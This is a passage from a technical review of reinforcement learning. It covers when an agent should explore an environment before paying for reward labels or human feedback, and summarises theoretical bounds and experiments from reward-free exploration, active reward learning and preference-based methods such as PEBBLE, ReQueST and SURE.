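Nobody appears to have demonstrated this in 2025 or 2026, though it is hard to be certain because researchers study similar problems under other names, such as active measuring and tool use. But Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, name only four works on paying to see rewards, the latest from 2024. Their agent decides when to survey the users of a health app about their motivation. It has to learn how motivation changes, but it is given the reward as a function of motivation. They also point out that an agent can stop paying to see rewards once it has good estimates of their averages, whereas a hidden state that keeps changing may be worth measuring indefinitely.

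Other recent agents do learn to give up reward for information. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) includes a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that gives 5. Pulling the eleventh arm loses about 0.85 on average compared with guessing among the first ten, but lets the agent collect 5 on every later pull. In hard tasks of this type, agents learned the optimal policy only if part of their network was trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards. Agents trained on reward alone struggled, which resembles the vicious circle in BAMCP, because information doesn't increase reward until the agent has learned to use it. However, these agents saw every reward without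 paying.

In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) come closer to active reinforcement learning. They train Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to buy readings from tools before guessing a hidden answer. The agent doesn't need to see its reward while it works, and the tasks are small enough to compare its decisions with an exact Bayes-optimal plan. But the prompt gives each tool's reliability and cost, so the agent has no transitions to learn.

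Wu and colleagues prove that a Transformer can approximate a broad class of learning procedures over a fixed number of steps, including ones that choose queries by their value of information. What the network learns depends on its training. If it is scored at each step, maximising those scores leads to the best final outcome only if the actions that score highest are also best for that outcome. Scoring immediate progress towards the reward could therefore train an agent not to explore first, because seeing where an action leads often helps only several steps later, when it saves a query.

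In another group of recent studies, the transitions come first because the researchers set that order. Chaudhari and colleagues start from stored experience that already contains the transitions, so their algorithm only chooses what to label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) has the same setup and uses the purchased labels to train a reward model, which then helps train the policy. Neither algorithm has to decide whether collecting the experience first was worthwhile.

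## What has been proved about exploring first and asking about rewards afterwards?

An algorithm that only chooses which stored experience to label depends on enough exploration having already been done. Theorists have calculated how many episodes are enough and, in some cases, how many rewards an agent must then query. Their results guarantee a good policy at the end of learning, which is a different aim from earning a high return throughout it.

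### Exploring for a reward that comes later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes and sees only states and actions. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function, possibly one designed to exploit gaps in its data, and must use the stored episodes to compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. The problem is to find how large K must be for this to work for every reward function at once.

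Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions in each state and H the number of steps in an episode, with each reward between 0 and 1. The agent can't learn every transition accurately, because it may hardly ever reach some states. Jin and colleagues give an example of a state that the agent reaches only once in a million episodes, even with the best policy for reaching it.

The agent can safely ignore states that no policy is likely to reach. Suppose it ignores a state at a given step if no policy reaches it at that step with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and reaching one can change the return by at most H. Ignoring all such combinations therefore changes a policy's value by at most SH × ε/(2SH²) × H = ε/2.

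For each state and step, the agent sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to get there. It saves the policies it tried, changing them to choose a random action on arrival. Then it repeatedly picks a saved policy at random and records an episode. With enough training, the recorded episodes visit every state-action pair worth covering at a rate at least 1/(2SAH) times the highest rate any policy could achieve.

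The agent estimates the transitions from these episodes, then uses them to calculate occupancies and estimate the value of any policy under any reward function. Jin and colleagues proved that, with enough episodes, all these value estimates are within ε of the truth at once. The policy the agent chooses is then worse than the best policy by at most 2ε, plus any planning error. The gap is 2ε, before planning error, when the agent overestimates the chosen policy's value by ε, underestimates the best policy's value by ε, and so rates the two equally.

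Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes that suffices is of order

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^7}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term can easily be the larger one in practice, although Jin and colleagues call it lower-order because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. With 20 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, it is 4,000 times as large as the first, and the two become equal only at ε = 1/40,000.

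A more direct method removes the second term. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, have the agent keep an upper limit on how wrong its value estimates could be for any policy and any reward. At each state-action pair, the limit combines a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits with the average limit at the next state. The agent always follows the policy with the largest limit, and stops when the limit at the start of an episode falls to ε/2. If δ is the allowed probability of failure, this takes on the order of

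$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\right)$$

episodes. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that their algorithm closely resembles one that Fiechter proposed in 1994 for finding the best policy for a single reward function.

Long episodes need not make the problem much harder. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1 and that the transitions are the same at every step. Their algorithm needs about S²A/ε² episodes, with only a logarithmic dependence on the episode length H. This matches the lower bound for their setting up to logarithmic factors.

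### The price of not knowing the reward

Jin and colleagues proved that any algorithm with their guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. The corresponding figure for a single reward function known from the start is SAH²/ε², so preparing for every possible reward increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S.

To see where the factor comes from, suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent wants to estimate the average reward in the next state. If a fixed reward function gives 1 in half of the states and 0 in the others, about 64 trials bring the average error down to 0.05. But if someone chooses the reward function after the trials, they can make it give 1 only in the states that came up too often. Keeping the average error at 0.05 then takes about 6,300 trials, roughly 100 times as many, because the agent has to estimate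 the whole distribution over next states instead of a single average.

Jin and colleagues' proof uses a state from which every action leads to many other states with nearly equal probability. They place about S copies of this state at the end of a branching path and let the reward function determine which copy the agent should visit. An agent that must be ready for any reward function has to learn the transition probabilities at every copy.

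This guarantee is stronger than an agent in active reinforcement learning needs, because the agent's reward function doesn't change in response to the data it collects. Jin and colleagues left open whether the factor of S would disappear for a single reward function that is fixed in advance but hidden during exploration.

*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm for a small set of reward functions, fixed in advance, that the agent doesn't see while exploring. When ε is small enough, the algorithm needs about H³SA/ε² episodes. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, even one that knows its single reward function from the start. The power of H is higher than it would be if the transitions were the same at every step. Extending the guarantee to all reward functions takes S times as many episodes.

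In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) considerably relax the earlier requirement that ε be small. Their algorithm learns how to explore from a sequence of artificial rewards. They also prove a tight lower bound for the harder problem of preparing for every reward.

These are worst-case results. The hardest environments of a given size take about as many episodes to learn without seeing rewards as with them. In an easier environment, seeing a reward early can still reduce the exploration needed, as it did in the two-room example when the first room's reward turned out to be 1.

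### Asking about stored experience

The number of exploratory episodes does not measure the cost of querying rewards. Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward function is usually not the main difficulty, because an agent that explores well visits every important state-action pair many times. That is true when each visit reveals a reward for free, but if a person has to judge every reward observed, the agent must choose which visits to ask about.

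Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, combine reward-free exploration with a method for making that choice. They assume that each state-action pair has a reward of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). A person asked about a pair z answers "good" with probability f\*(z), and the true reward is 1 if that probability is above one half. They also assume that f\*(z) always differs from one half by more than some margin Δ > 0. For instance, if the person answers correctly at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.3.

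The agent first explores with all rewards set to zero. It plans as if a bonus for rarely visited pairs were a reward, so it keeps heading for parts of the environment where its transition estimates are poor. It stores every pair it visits.

The agent then chooses its questions from the stored pairs. It starts with a class of functions F, which it assumes contains f\*. At each step, it considers functions in F that nearly agree on the pairs it has already chosen, and finds the stored pair on which two such functions differ most. It adds that pair to its list. The choice doesn't depend on the answers, so the agent can send the whole list to a person at once. It then fits a function to the answers and labels a pair good if the fitted value is above one half.

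Finally, it uses these rewards and the stored transitions to compute a policy. When the environment is a plain table of states and actions, the number of exploratory episodes that suffices is of order

$$\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon},$$

and the number of queries is of order

$$\frac{H\,\dim^2}{\Delta^2},$$

in both cases ignoring logarithmic factors. Here dim measures the complexity of F. It is the larger of two quantities. One, the *eluder dimension*, reflects how long a sequence of pairs can be if the answers to earlier ones never determine the next. The other reflects how many functions it takes to approximate every function in F closely. If each pair has a known list of features and f\* depends on a weighted sum of them, dim is roughly the number of features. The factor of H appears because the agent learns a separate reward function for each step of an episode.

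The query bound follows from how quickly the disagreement shrinks. After N choices at one step of the episode, the disagreements on the chosen pairs add up to no more than about dim × √N. The agent always chooses the pair with the largest disagreement, and disagreements never increase, so the largest remaining disagreement is at most the average over the chosen pairs, which is about dim/√N or less. Once N reaches about dim²/Δ², the largest remaining disagreement is no larger than Δ. The fitted function is then close enough to f\* to fall on the correct side of one half for every stored pair.

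This also helps explain why the leading term in the episode bound contains S rather than S². With high probability the agent plans with the correct rewards at every pair it visited, so it needs to prepare for only one reward function. The second term still contains S², but it is the larger term only when ε is above about H/S, which is 0.1 for an environment with 100 states and 10 steps.

Kong and Yang tested the method in small simulated environments with two steps per episode, 20 states, and answers that depended on five features. The agent always explored for 2,000 steps before asking anything. At a margin of 0.05, where the simulated person could be right as little as 55% of the time, it needed about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best return and about 150 to get within 0.01. An agent that chose stored pairs at random needed about 200 to get within 0.02.

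Both agents asked their questions after the same kind of exploration, so the difference between 70 and 200 measures only the benefit of choosing questions well. Kong and Yang did not test an agent that asked while exploring. They also fixed the 2,000 steps in advance, so the comparison of 150 queries with 2,000 steps doesn't show how much exploration the task required.

With 100 queries, the average shortfall was much smaller at larger margins: 0.05 at a margin of 0.02, 0.02 at a margin of 0.05, and 0.005 at a margin of 0.1.

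### Why so few queries are enough

Kong and Yang's query bound doesn't depend on ε. Finding a policy ten times closer to the best may take a hundred times as many episodes, but it takes no more queries. Kong and Yang contrast this with standard algorithms, whose query requirement grows as 1/ε². But standard algorithms observe a reward at every step and aren't designed to save queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploring first.

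Because of the margin, the number of reward queries does not depend on ε. Once the agent knows which stored pairs are good and which are bad, its rewards are exact, and further answers would add no information. Only the transitions still need more precise estimates.

Kong and Yang extend the method to rewards with more than two levels (0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1). The average answer must then stay more than Δ away from every boundary between levels. The boundaries are 1/n apart, so Δ must be less than 1/(2n), and the query bound grows at least as fast as n². To approximate a continuous reward to within ε, an agent would need about 1/ε levels, and its query bound would again grow as 1/ε².

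The dependence on ε also returns if some pairs are close calls. Kong and Yang replace the fixed margin with an assumption that close calls are rare under every policy. In the most favourable case they consider, where the probability of a pair within x of one half is at most proportional to x, the query bound for a table grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16.

An agent can also get a bound on queries that doesn't depend on ε without exploring first. Suppose there are 60 pairs and the person is right at least 80% of the time. If the agent asks 40 times about each pair and takes the majority answer, it labels all 60 correctly with probability above 95%. It could ask only on its first 40 visits to each pair, as First-N does, for a total of at most 2,400 queries.

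The other saving comes from a simple reward function. With five features, dim² is 25. If the rewards at 60 pairs are unrelated, dim is 60 and dim² is 3,600. Before constants and logarithmic factors, Kong and Yang's bound with Δ = 0.3 is then 40,000 queries for each step of the episode, much worse than the 2,400 that majority voting needs. Their method is useful when one answer gives information about many pairs.

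Exploring first isn't necessary for this saving either. Suppose the agent explores in the same way but asks about the pair it is visiting whenever the functions it still considers possible disagree about that pair by more than a fixed fraction of Δ. Part of Kong and Yang's proof limits the number of such disagreements, whatever order the pairs come in, to about dim²/Δ² for each step of the episode, as before. This agent might remain unsure about pairs it seldom visits, but those have little effect on its return.

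An agent that waits to ask about rewards can compare all the stored pairs before choosing which to ask about. Unlike Krueger and colleagues' agents, it can also ask about one pair repeatedly without returning to it.

Kong and Yang's method also makes little use of the transitions when it chooses questions. It explores to find out which pairs occur, but then tries to label all of them correctly. In Late Fork, with no known relationship between rewards, it would be as likely to ask about the forced steps as about the fork. The theorem therefore doesn't test Krueger and colleagues' reason for learning transitions first, that transitions show which rewards can affect the choice of policy.

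### Comparisons between whole episodes

REGIME, a method from *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to that idea. People compare two recorded episodes and say which they prefer. The rewards are weighted sums of D known features, and the agent has to learn the weights.

REGIME first explores without rewards to estimate the transitions. It can then calculate the expected total of each feature over an episode for any policy. For each comparison, it picks the two policies whose expected totals differ most in a direction that earlier comparisons have covered poorly, runs each policy once, and stores the two episodes. It shows the episodes to people only after collecting all of them. It then finds the feature weights that make people's preferences most probable, and computes the best policy for those weights.

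If every state-action pair has its own feature, a policy's expected features are its occupancies, so the agent chooses comparisons based on differences in occupancy. In Late Fork, the forced steps cancel out and every useful comparison is between the two final actions. This is the saving Krueger and colleagues had in mind. However, REGIME plans all its comparisons before it gets any answers, so it can't drop a policy that the first few answers show to be poor.

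Zhan and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring one episode to another depends on the difference x between their total rewards, through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They prove that REGIME finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{\kappa^2D^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

if one ignores logarithmic factors, the length of an episode and the sizes of the features and weights. The number doesn't otherwise depend on how many states there are. Unlike Kong and Yang's bound, it grows as ε shrinks, because REGIME has to estimate continuous weights.

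The factor κ reflects how little people's preferences reveal when one episode is far better than the other. Almost everyone then gives the same answer, whether the difference is large or very large. If total rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, Zhan and colleagues' definition of κ gives

$$\kappa = 2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}.$$

(In their paper, the exponents in this formula contain 2$r_{\max}$, which would make κ larger.) κ² is about 26 when $r_{\max}$ is 1 and about 22,600 when $r_{\max}$ is 5.

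Zhan and colleagues avoid some of this growth by having people compare two actions in the same state instead of two whole episodes. The factor then depends on how much reward the agent can lose through a single bad action, which is often far less than the total reward of an episode. But the person has to judge how well each action would turn out if the agent acted optimally afterwards, which may be hard for an untrained rater.

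They compare REGIME with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which asks for a new preference after each new pair of episodes. With the same simplifications, both algorithms need a number of pairs of episodes of order

$$\frac{S^2AD+\kappa^2D^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

REGIME learns the transitions without human judgements, so it needs them only for the second term, whereas the earlier algorithm needs one for every pair.

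With 100 states, three actions, five features and $r_{\max}$ = 1, the bound on human judgements falls by a factor of more than 200. If each state-action pair has its own feature, it falls only by a factor of about five, and with $r_{\max}$ = 5 it falls by less than 1%. As with Kong and Yang's method, the saving is largest when the rewards are much simpler than the transitions. These figures compare upper bounds, so an algorithm that alternates between exploring and asking may need fewer judgements than its bound allows.

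Regardless of these figures, collecting the episodes first lets many people judge different pairs of episodes at the same time, without waiting for the agent to collect more. Researchers can also adjust the learning algorithm afterwards without asking people to judge again.

### One exploration phase for many tasks

An agent can reuse what it learned about the transitions when it gets a new task in the same environment. Jin and colleagues study this kind of reuse because designers often revise a reward function several times before it produces the behaviour they want. Their guarantee covers any number of revisions without further exploration.

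Kong and Yang's method also works for several tasks, and the number of exploratory episodes it needs grows only as the logarithm of the number of tasks, or as a power of that logarithm. REGIME can also reuse its stored episodes for many tasks if each reward function is a weighted sum of the same features. Both methods still require people to answer questions about each new task.

Sharing the exploration cost across tasks can change whether exploring is worthwhile. In the two-room example with c = 2, d = 4, p = 1/2 and 21 episodes per task, an agent with a single task does best by never querying, which earns 10.5 on average. Trying R first would lower this to 8.0, because exploration costs 4 and what the agent learns adds only 1.5.

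Now suppose the agent faces three tasks in a row, each with new, independent rewards in X and Y but the same transitions. Trying R at the start still lowers the total by 4, but the gain of 1.5 now comes three times. The expected total is 32.0, and no other plan has an expected total above 31.5. This works only if the transitions stay the same from task to task.

### A good final policy or a high return

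Jin and colleagues, Kong and Yang, and Zhan and colleagues count the episodes or human judgements an agent needs to produce a good policy. These counts leave out the reward the agent gives up while learning, which the return in active reinforcement learning reflects.

The two criteria can favour different orders. In the two-room example with c = 1 and d = 2, the agent that queries first earns 11.0 on average, and the agent that explores first earns 10.5. Both end with the best policy, but the agent that explores first makes half a query on average instead of one. Exploring first is therefore better when judged by the number of queries needed for a good final policy, even though it earns less.

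The theorems show that exploring first is sufficient for a good final policy. Proving that it is also the best order would require showing that agents can't do better by mixing exploration with queries. These papers don't attempt this for either criterion.

Their bounds can still give a rough idea of the reward lost. Suppose an agent has E episodes, each worth at most 1, and its policy after K exploratory episodes falls short of the best by about $\sqrt{C/K}$, where C depends on the size of the environment. If the exploratory episodes earn nothing, the total loss is about

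$$K+E\sqrt{C/K}.$$

The loss is smallest, at about $1.9\,C^{1/3}E^{2/3}$, when K is about $0.63\,C^{1/3}E^{2/3}$. With C = 60 and a million episodes, the agent should explore for about 25,000 episodes and loses about 74,000 in total. Query costs don't change the exponent if the number of queries grows no faster than 1/ε².

The exponent of 2/3 matches that in the worst case for a bandit with paid observations. So in the worst case, exploring first doesn't make the loss grow faster with the number of episodes, but it can make the loss many times larger when the environment has many states.

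## Does the order help with learned models and human feedback?

The theorems on two-phase learning apply to environments whose states fit in a table, or whose features someone has already chosen. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it can't learn its transitions by counting visits. Researchers use neural networks instead, because a network can generalise from its training images to similar ones.

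It is harder to tell why exploring first helps when the agent uses a neural network. With a table, experience without rewards usually improves only the agent's estimates of the transitions. With a neural network, it can also improve the features that the network extracts from images and give the agent practice at moving. Either benefit could reduce the number of reward queries the agent needs, even if the agent never uses its transition estimates to choose those queries.

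### Practice before the first question

When a person compares two clips of a robot twitching on the floor, the robot learns very little about how to walk. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore has its agents practise for 10,000 steps before the first comparison. During practice, an agent stores every state it visits and receives an artificial reward of $\log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$ for a state $s$, where $s_k$ is the k-th nearest state in its store. Unfamiliar states bring the most reward, so the agent keeps trying new movements.

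A judge then compares pairs of short clips, and the agent fits a reward model to the judge's choices. It uses this model to assign rewards to all its stored experience, including experience from the practice, and trains its policy on the result. As training continues, the agent collects more comparisons, updates the reward model and relabels all the stored experience.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk from 1,400 comparisons between clips. A program made each comparison by checking which clip earned more of the true reward, which the robot couldn't see. Averaged over ten runs, robots that practised first learned faster and ended up walking better than robots that didn't, with the same number of comparisons. The learning curves include the practice steps, so they account for the time spent exploring.

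This is nearly the experiment needed to judge the order, since it holds the number of queries fixed and varies only whether reward-free experience comes first. But practice gave the robots more varied clips to show the judge, a policy that already produced coherent movements, and 10,000 steps of useful training data, and only the clips concern the quality of the queries.

A second comparison shows that the gain doesn't depend entirely on extra training data. Lee and colleagues added the same practice to their version of the 2017 method from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which trains its policy only on fresh experience and can't reuse the practice data. Practice still improved results for the four-legged robot and for a two-legged walker. The gain could still come from the better starting policy. To separate that effect from the effect of the first clips, an experimenter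 could let all the robots practise but draw the first clips for half of them from random movement.

Asking about pairs of clips for which the reward model was uncertain worked better than choosing pairs at random for the four-legged robot, but made no difference for the walker and a running robot. On those easier tasks, practice probably helped by making the clips more varied or the policy more skilled, not by helping the agent work out which rewards mattered. PEBBLE has no explicit model of the transitions, so it can't calculate occupancies or identify a reward that every policy collects.

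### Questions about simulated behaviour

A *dynamics model* is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. An agent with such a model can simulate behaviour and ask a person to judge it without carrying it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method of this kind called ReQueST. It first trains the dynamics model on experience without rewards. It then searches for a simulated trajectory τ that maximises

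$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The first term measures how useful a judgement of τ should be. The second measures how probable τ is under the dynamics model, and λ sets how realistic τ must be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn, which favour trajectories on which several reward models disagree, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike any the person has judged. High predicted rewards are worth checking because a planner would otherwise exploit any that are wrong.

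One test used a racing game in which the agent sees the track from above. A simulated judge labelled each step good if the car reached a new patch of road, unsafe if it left the road, and neutral otherwise. With the same number of labels, ReQueST's agent drove better than agents whose questions came from real driving. Those agents seldom left the road while collecting questions, so their reward models had few examples of unsafe driving. Of ReQueST's four kinds of question, removing those with low predicted reward hurt its performance most.

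All these agents planned with the same dynamics model, so the difference came from where they got their questions. ReQueST also did better than an agent that asked about random drives simulated by the same model. To do this well, an agent therefore had to use the model to search for informative questions, not just to simulate drives. However, Reddy and colleagues ran each method with only three random seeds, and their simulated judge made no mistakes.

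Their most striking result is weaker evidence about learned transitions. In a navigation task, an agent learned from one corner of a square, near its goal, then had to start from the opposite corner, near a trap. Agents that asked only about places they had visited learned nothing about the trap and never reached the goal from the new corner. ReQueST could ask about places the agent had never been, so it identified every unsafe state and avoided the trap. But the researchers had written the dynamics for this task by hand, and they set λ to 0, so the dynamics played no part in choosing the questions.

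When the agent's starting corner stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than asking about real experience, and sometimes did worse. An agent that starts next to its goal gains little from asking about a distant trap. ReQueST can also more easily ask irrelevant questions, because it has more freedom in choosing them.

### When people also supply the transitions

Reddy and colleagues trained their racing model on random driving, which needs no human labour in a game but would be dangerous on a road. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, had people explore instead. Their agent has a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena and must collect three apples without falling off the edge.

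Twenty contractors each spent eight hours moving around the arena, which gave the dynamics model about ten million frames. Contractors then watched simulated clips and drew a curve for each, showing how much reward each moment deserved. They drew 500 curves for random clips and 200 for clips with especially high or low predicted reward, which took ten hours in total.

Learning the transitions took 16 times as much human time as learning the rewards. Even if an agent that asked about rewards from the start had needed ten times as many curves, it would have used 100 hours of labour instead of 170, so saving queries can't justify learning the transitions first here.

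The order might help with safety. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which saw the true rewards, learned to collect all three apples but fell off the edge more than 900 times during training. The ReQueST agent collected two on average, and its training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls. All of those falls were mistakes by the contractors. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording of a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. They point out that the method usually needs states that look nearly unsafe, such as standing close to an edge. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor does not encounter such a state before it drops the cup.

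The balance also changes if one dynamics model serves many tasks, as Reddy and colleagues suggest. At ten hours of feedback per task, total feedback time would equal the 160 hours of exploration after 16 tasks in the same arena.

More feedback stopped improving the agent's score fairly early, after about 250 curves, while the dynamics model's predictions kept improving smoothly with more data. Beyond that point, a better simulator might have helped more than further feedback.

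ReQueST's search for informative questions takes a lot of computing, and the person has to wait while the program produces each new batch. In a recent successor, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also start by training a simulator on recordings without rewards, but they replace the search with a person, who plays in the simulator for a few minutes and can crash as often as they like. The program cuts the play into clips and asks the person which of two is better and why.

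The reason for a preference affects how strongly the reward model should separate the clips. For example, the program might record 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 when the person rejects the other clip as unsafe. With REGIME's comparison function, 0.75 corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 in total reward, while 1 pushes the difference up without limit. The person can therefore make safety count for more without answering extra questions.

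In tests with real users on racing games, generating clips from human play took much less computing time than other methods and sometimes improved the final driving. Including reasons in the feedback could make the agent safer, though it sometimes worsened performance or another aspect of safety. Kazantzidis and colleagues show that a person can specify a task in a simulator trained without rewards. However, their comparisons concern how to obtain the clips and feedback, not whether to learn the simulator first.

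### When the log already exists

Suppose the clinic has stored years of temperature charts and test results, and doctors can judge any past case for £5,000. The clinic has already collected and paid for all the transitions it will get, so it no longer has to weigh exploration against queries. The remaining question is how much those transitions can help it choose which cases to send to the doctors.

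The algorithm that Chaudhari and colleagues studied sets missing rewards to zero, or to the lowest possible reward, and trains a policy on the log. It doesn't fit a reward model, so a label on one state gives no information about others. They compared several simple ways of choosing states. These are some of the average returns when the algorithm labelled half of them:

| Environment | States the current policy visits | States common in the log | Random states | Best possible choice |
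|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 16.4 | 15.4 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| Cliff walk | −86.7 | −165.9 | −1,235.8 | −75.0 |
| Two connected rooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The first method picks states one at a time and updates the policy after each label, so it uses both the transitions and the earlier labels. It did best in three environments. In the fourth it did as badly as the method that favours common states, because a policy trained on a few labels rarely finds the passage between the rooms. Knowing the transitions doesn't prevent this if the agent only considers the states its current policy reaches.

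Brute force can't find the best set of states to label even in small problems, since 50 states and 25 labels give about 10¹⁴ sets to try. Adding one state at a time, always the one that raises the final return most, came close to the best set in at most 1,250 trials. But each trial requires the true return of a trained policy, which an agent short of feedback usually can't get. The search was mainly useful for showing which labels matter. The best sets contained states along high-return routes, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a slip, and, early on, states with penalties.

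### What more labels can improve

An algorithm that keeps its labels can fit a reward model and estimate the missing rewards. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* proves a bound for this case that separates what labels can improve from what they can't. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. Let π\* be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy learned from the log and the labels. With high probability,

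$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \Gamma(\mathcal{D}) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\sum_{s,a} d^*(s,a)\,\sigma(s,a)^2}.$$

J is expected return, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The first term on the right depends on the log $\mathcal{D}$ but not on the labels, so if the log hardly covers a good route, this term stays large even after the doctors have judged every case. In the second term, d\*(s, a) is the share of time the best policy spends on the pair (s, a), with later steps counting less. σ(s, a) measures uncertainty about the pair's reward, and α sets the width of the confidence interval.

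If every pair has its own feature, σ² can be as simple as 1/(1 + n) after n labels. Suppose the best policy spends 30% of its time on a pair. That pair adds 0.3 to the sum with no labels and 0.075 with three. A pair that the best policy never visits adds nothing.

Only the best policy's pairs appear, because the algorithm uses cautious reward estimates, which with high probability never exceed the true rewards. Errors in these estimates therefore can't make a poor policy look better than it is. They can make the best policy look worse, but only if the algorithm underestimates rewards on pairs that policy visits.

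This weighting has the same flaw as Regan and Boutilier's because it counts unavoidable rewards. If Late Fork has four forced steps and one choice, and all steps count nearly equally, the forced steps make up about 80% of the sum at the start. Paying to label them would shrink the bound without improving the policy.

In this problem the log is fixed, so the agent can't explore further. If it could, it could use the two terms as a rough guide to what to do next. A large first term would be a reason to collect more transitions, and a large second term would be a reason to buy labels. However, such bounds are often too loose to compare directly.

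### Using reachability to choose labels

The best policy's occupancies are unknown while the algorithm is choosing labels, so the researchers replace them with an estimate based on its current policy. Their method, SURE, repeats four steps:

1. Fit a cautious reward model to the labels so far, and use it to train a policy on the log.
2. Take the stored state-action pairs with the highest estimated values as targets.
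3. For each unlabelled pair, estimate how much the current policy would go on to visit states like the targets. Mix this reachability score with how common the pair is in the log, in case the current values are wrong.
4. Multiply the result by σ²/(1 + σ²), and buy a label for the pair with the highest product.

Step 3 uses *successor features*. The vector $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of a state-action pair. The pair's successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent starts from that pair and then follows policy π. The agent can learn them from transitions alone. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $w$, the pair's value under π is $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$.

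*Behaviour foundation models* take this idea further. They train on experience without rewards to prepare policies for many possible tasks, then use a few labelled states to identify the task. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many features describe the reward, not on the number of states. With eight features and no noise, eight labels are enough to determine w if the feature vectors of the labelled pairs are linearly independent.

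The first test of SURE used eight known features, 48 states and 4,096 stored transitions. SURE needed 12 labels, including four chosen at random to get started, to reach 95% of the return possible with full labels. Choosing all labels at random took 132 labels to reach the same level. A version that calculated the exact reduction in uncertainty for every candidate did no better than SURE.

In the harder tests, the algorithm had to learn its features from the data. The researchers ran each method 50 times on three navigation tasks and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. This is the percentage of distinct states that needed labels to reach 95% of the return with full labels:

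| Task | SURE | Reachability only | Uncertainty only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the remaining navigation task, which had two rooms and a much smaller log, SURE needed 3.17%.

The comparison between SURE and the uncertainty-only version gives the clearest evidence that transitions can direct queries. SURE also used the transitions to choose its labels, and it needed about a tenth as many labels as the uncertainty-only version in the medium maze and between a quarter and a third as many for the running robot. Both trained their policies on the same log in the same way, so better features or extra data can't explain the difference.

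The benefit depended on how good a policy the researchers wanted. To reach 80% of the full return on HalfCheetah, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of states and the uncertainty-only version needed 0.31%. Reachability also depends on rewards as well as transitions, because the targets depend on earlier labels. The algorithm learned transitions first, but it still had to learn some rewards before it could choose which routes to query.

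An adaptation of Lindner and colleagues' method, which selects queries about differences between candidate policies, came second in both mazes, at 0.32% and 0.64%. On HalfCheetah it needed 6.18%, nearly as much as random choice. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of estimating each policy's return in a more complicated task.

SURE kept its advantage with two other learning algorithms, where random choice needed 4.4 to 13.7 times as many labels as SURE to reach 90% of the full return. But labelling even a small percentage of a large log can be expensive. The medium maze had two million stored transitions, so 0.20% would be about 4,000 labels if nearly all the states were distinct. At the clinic's price of £5,000 each, those labels would cost £20 million.

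### When the learned dynamics are wrong

All these methods can choose the wrong questions if the agent is wrong about where its actions lead. At the two-visit clinic, the fast treatment clears 70% of fevers and the slow one 50%. If a poor estimate puts both at 60%, the clinic concludes that the first treatment doesn't affect who returns with a fever, and that it can choose between the fast and slow treatments without evaluating anything at the second visit.

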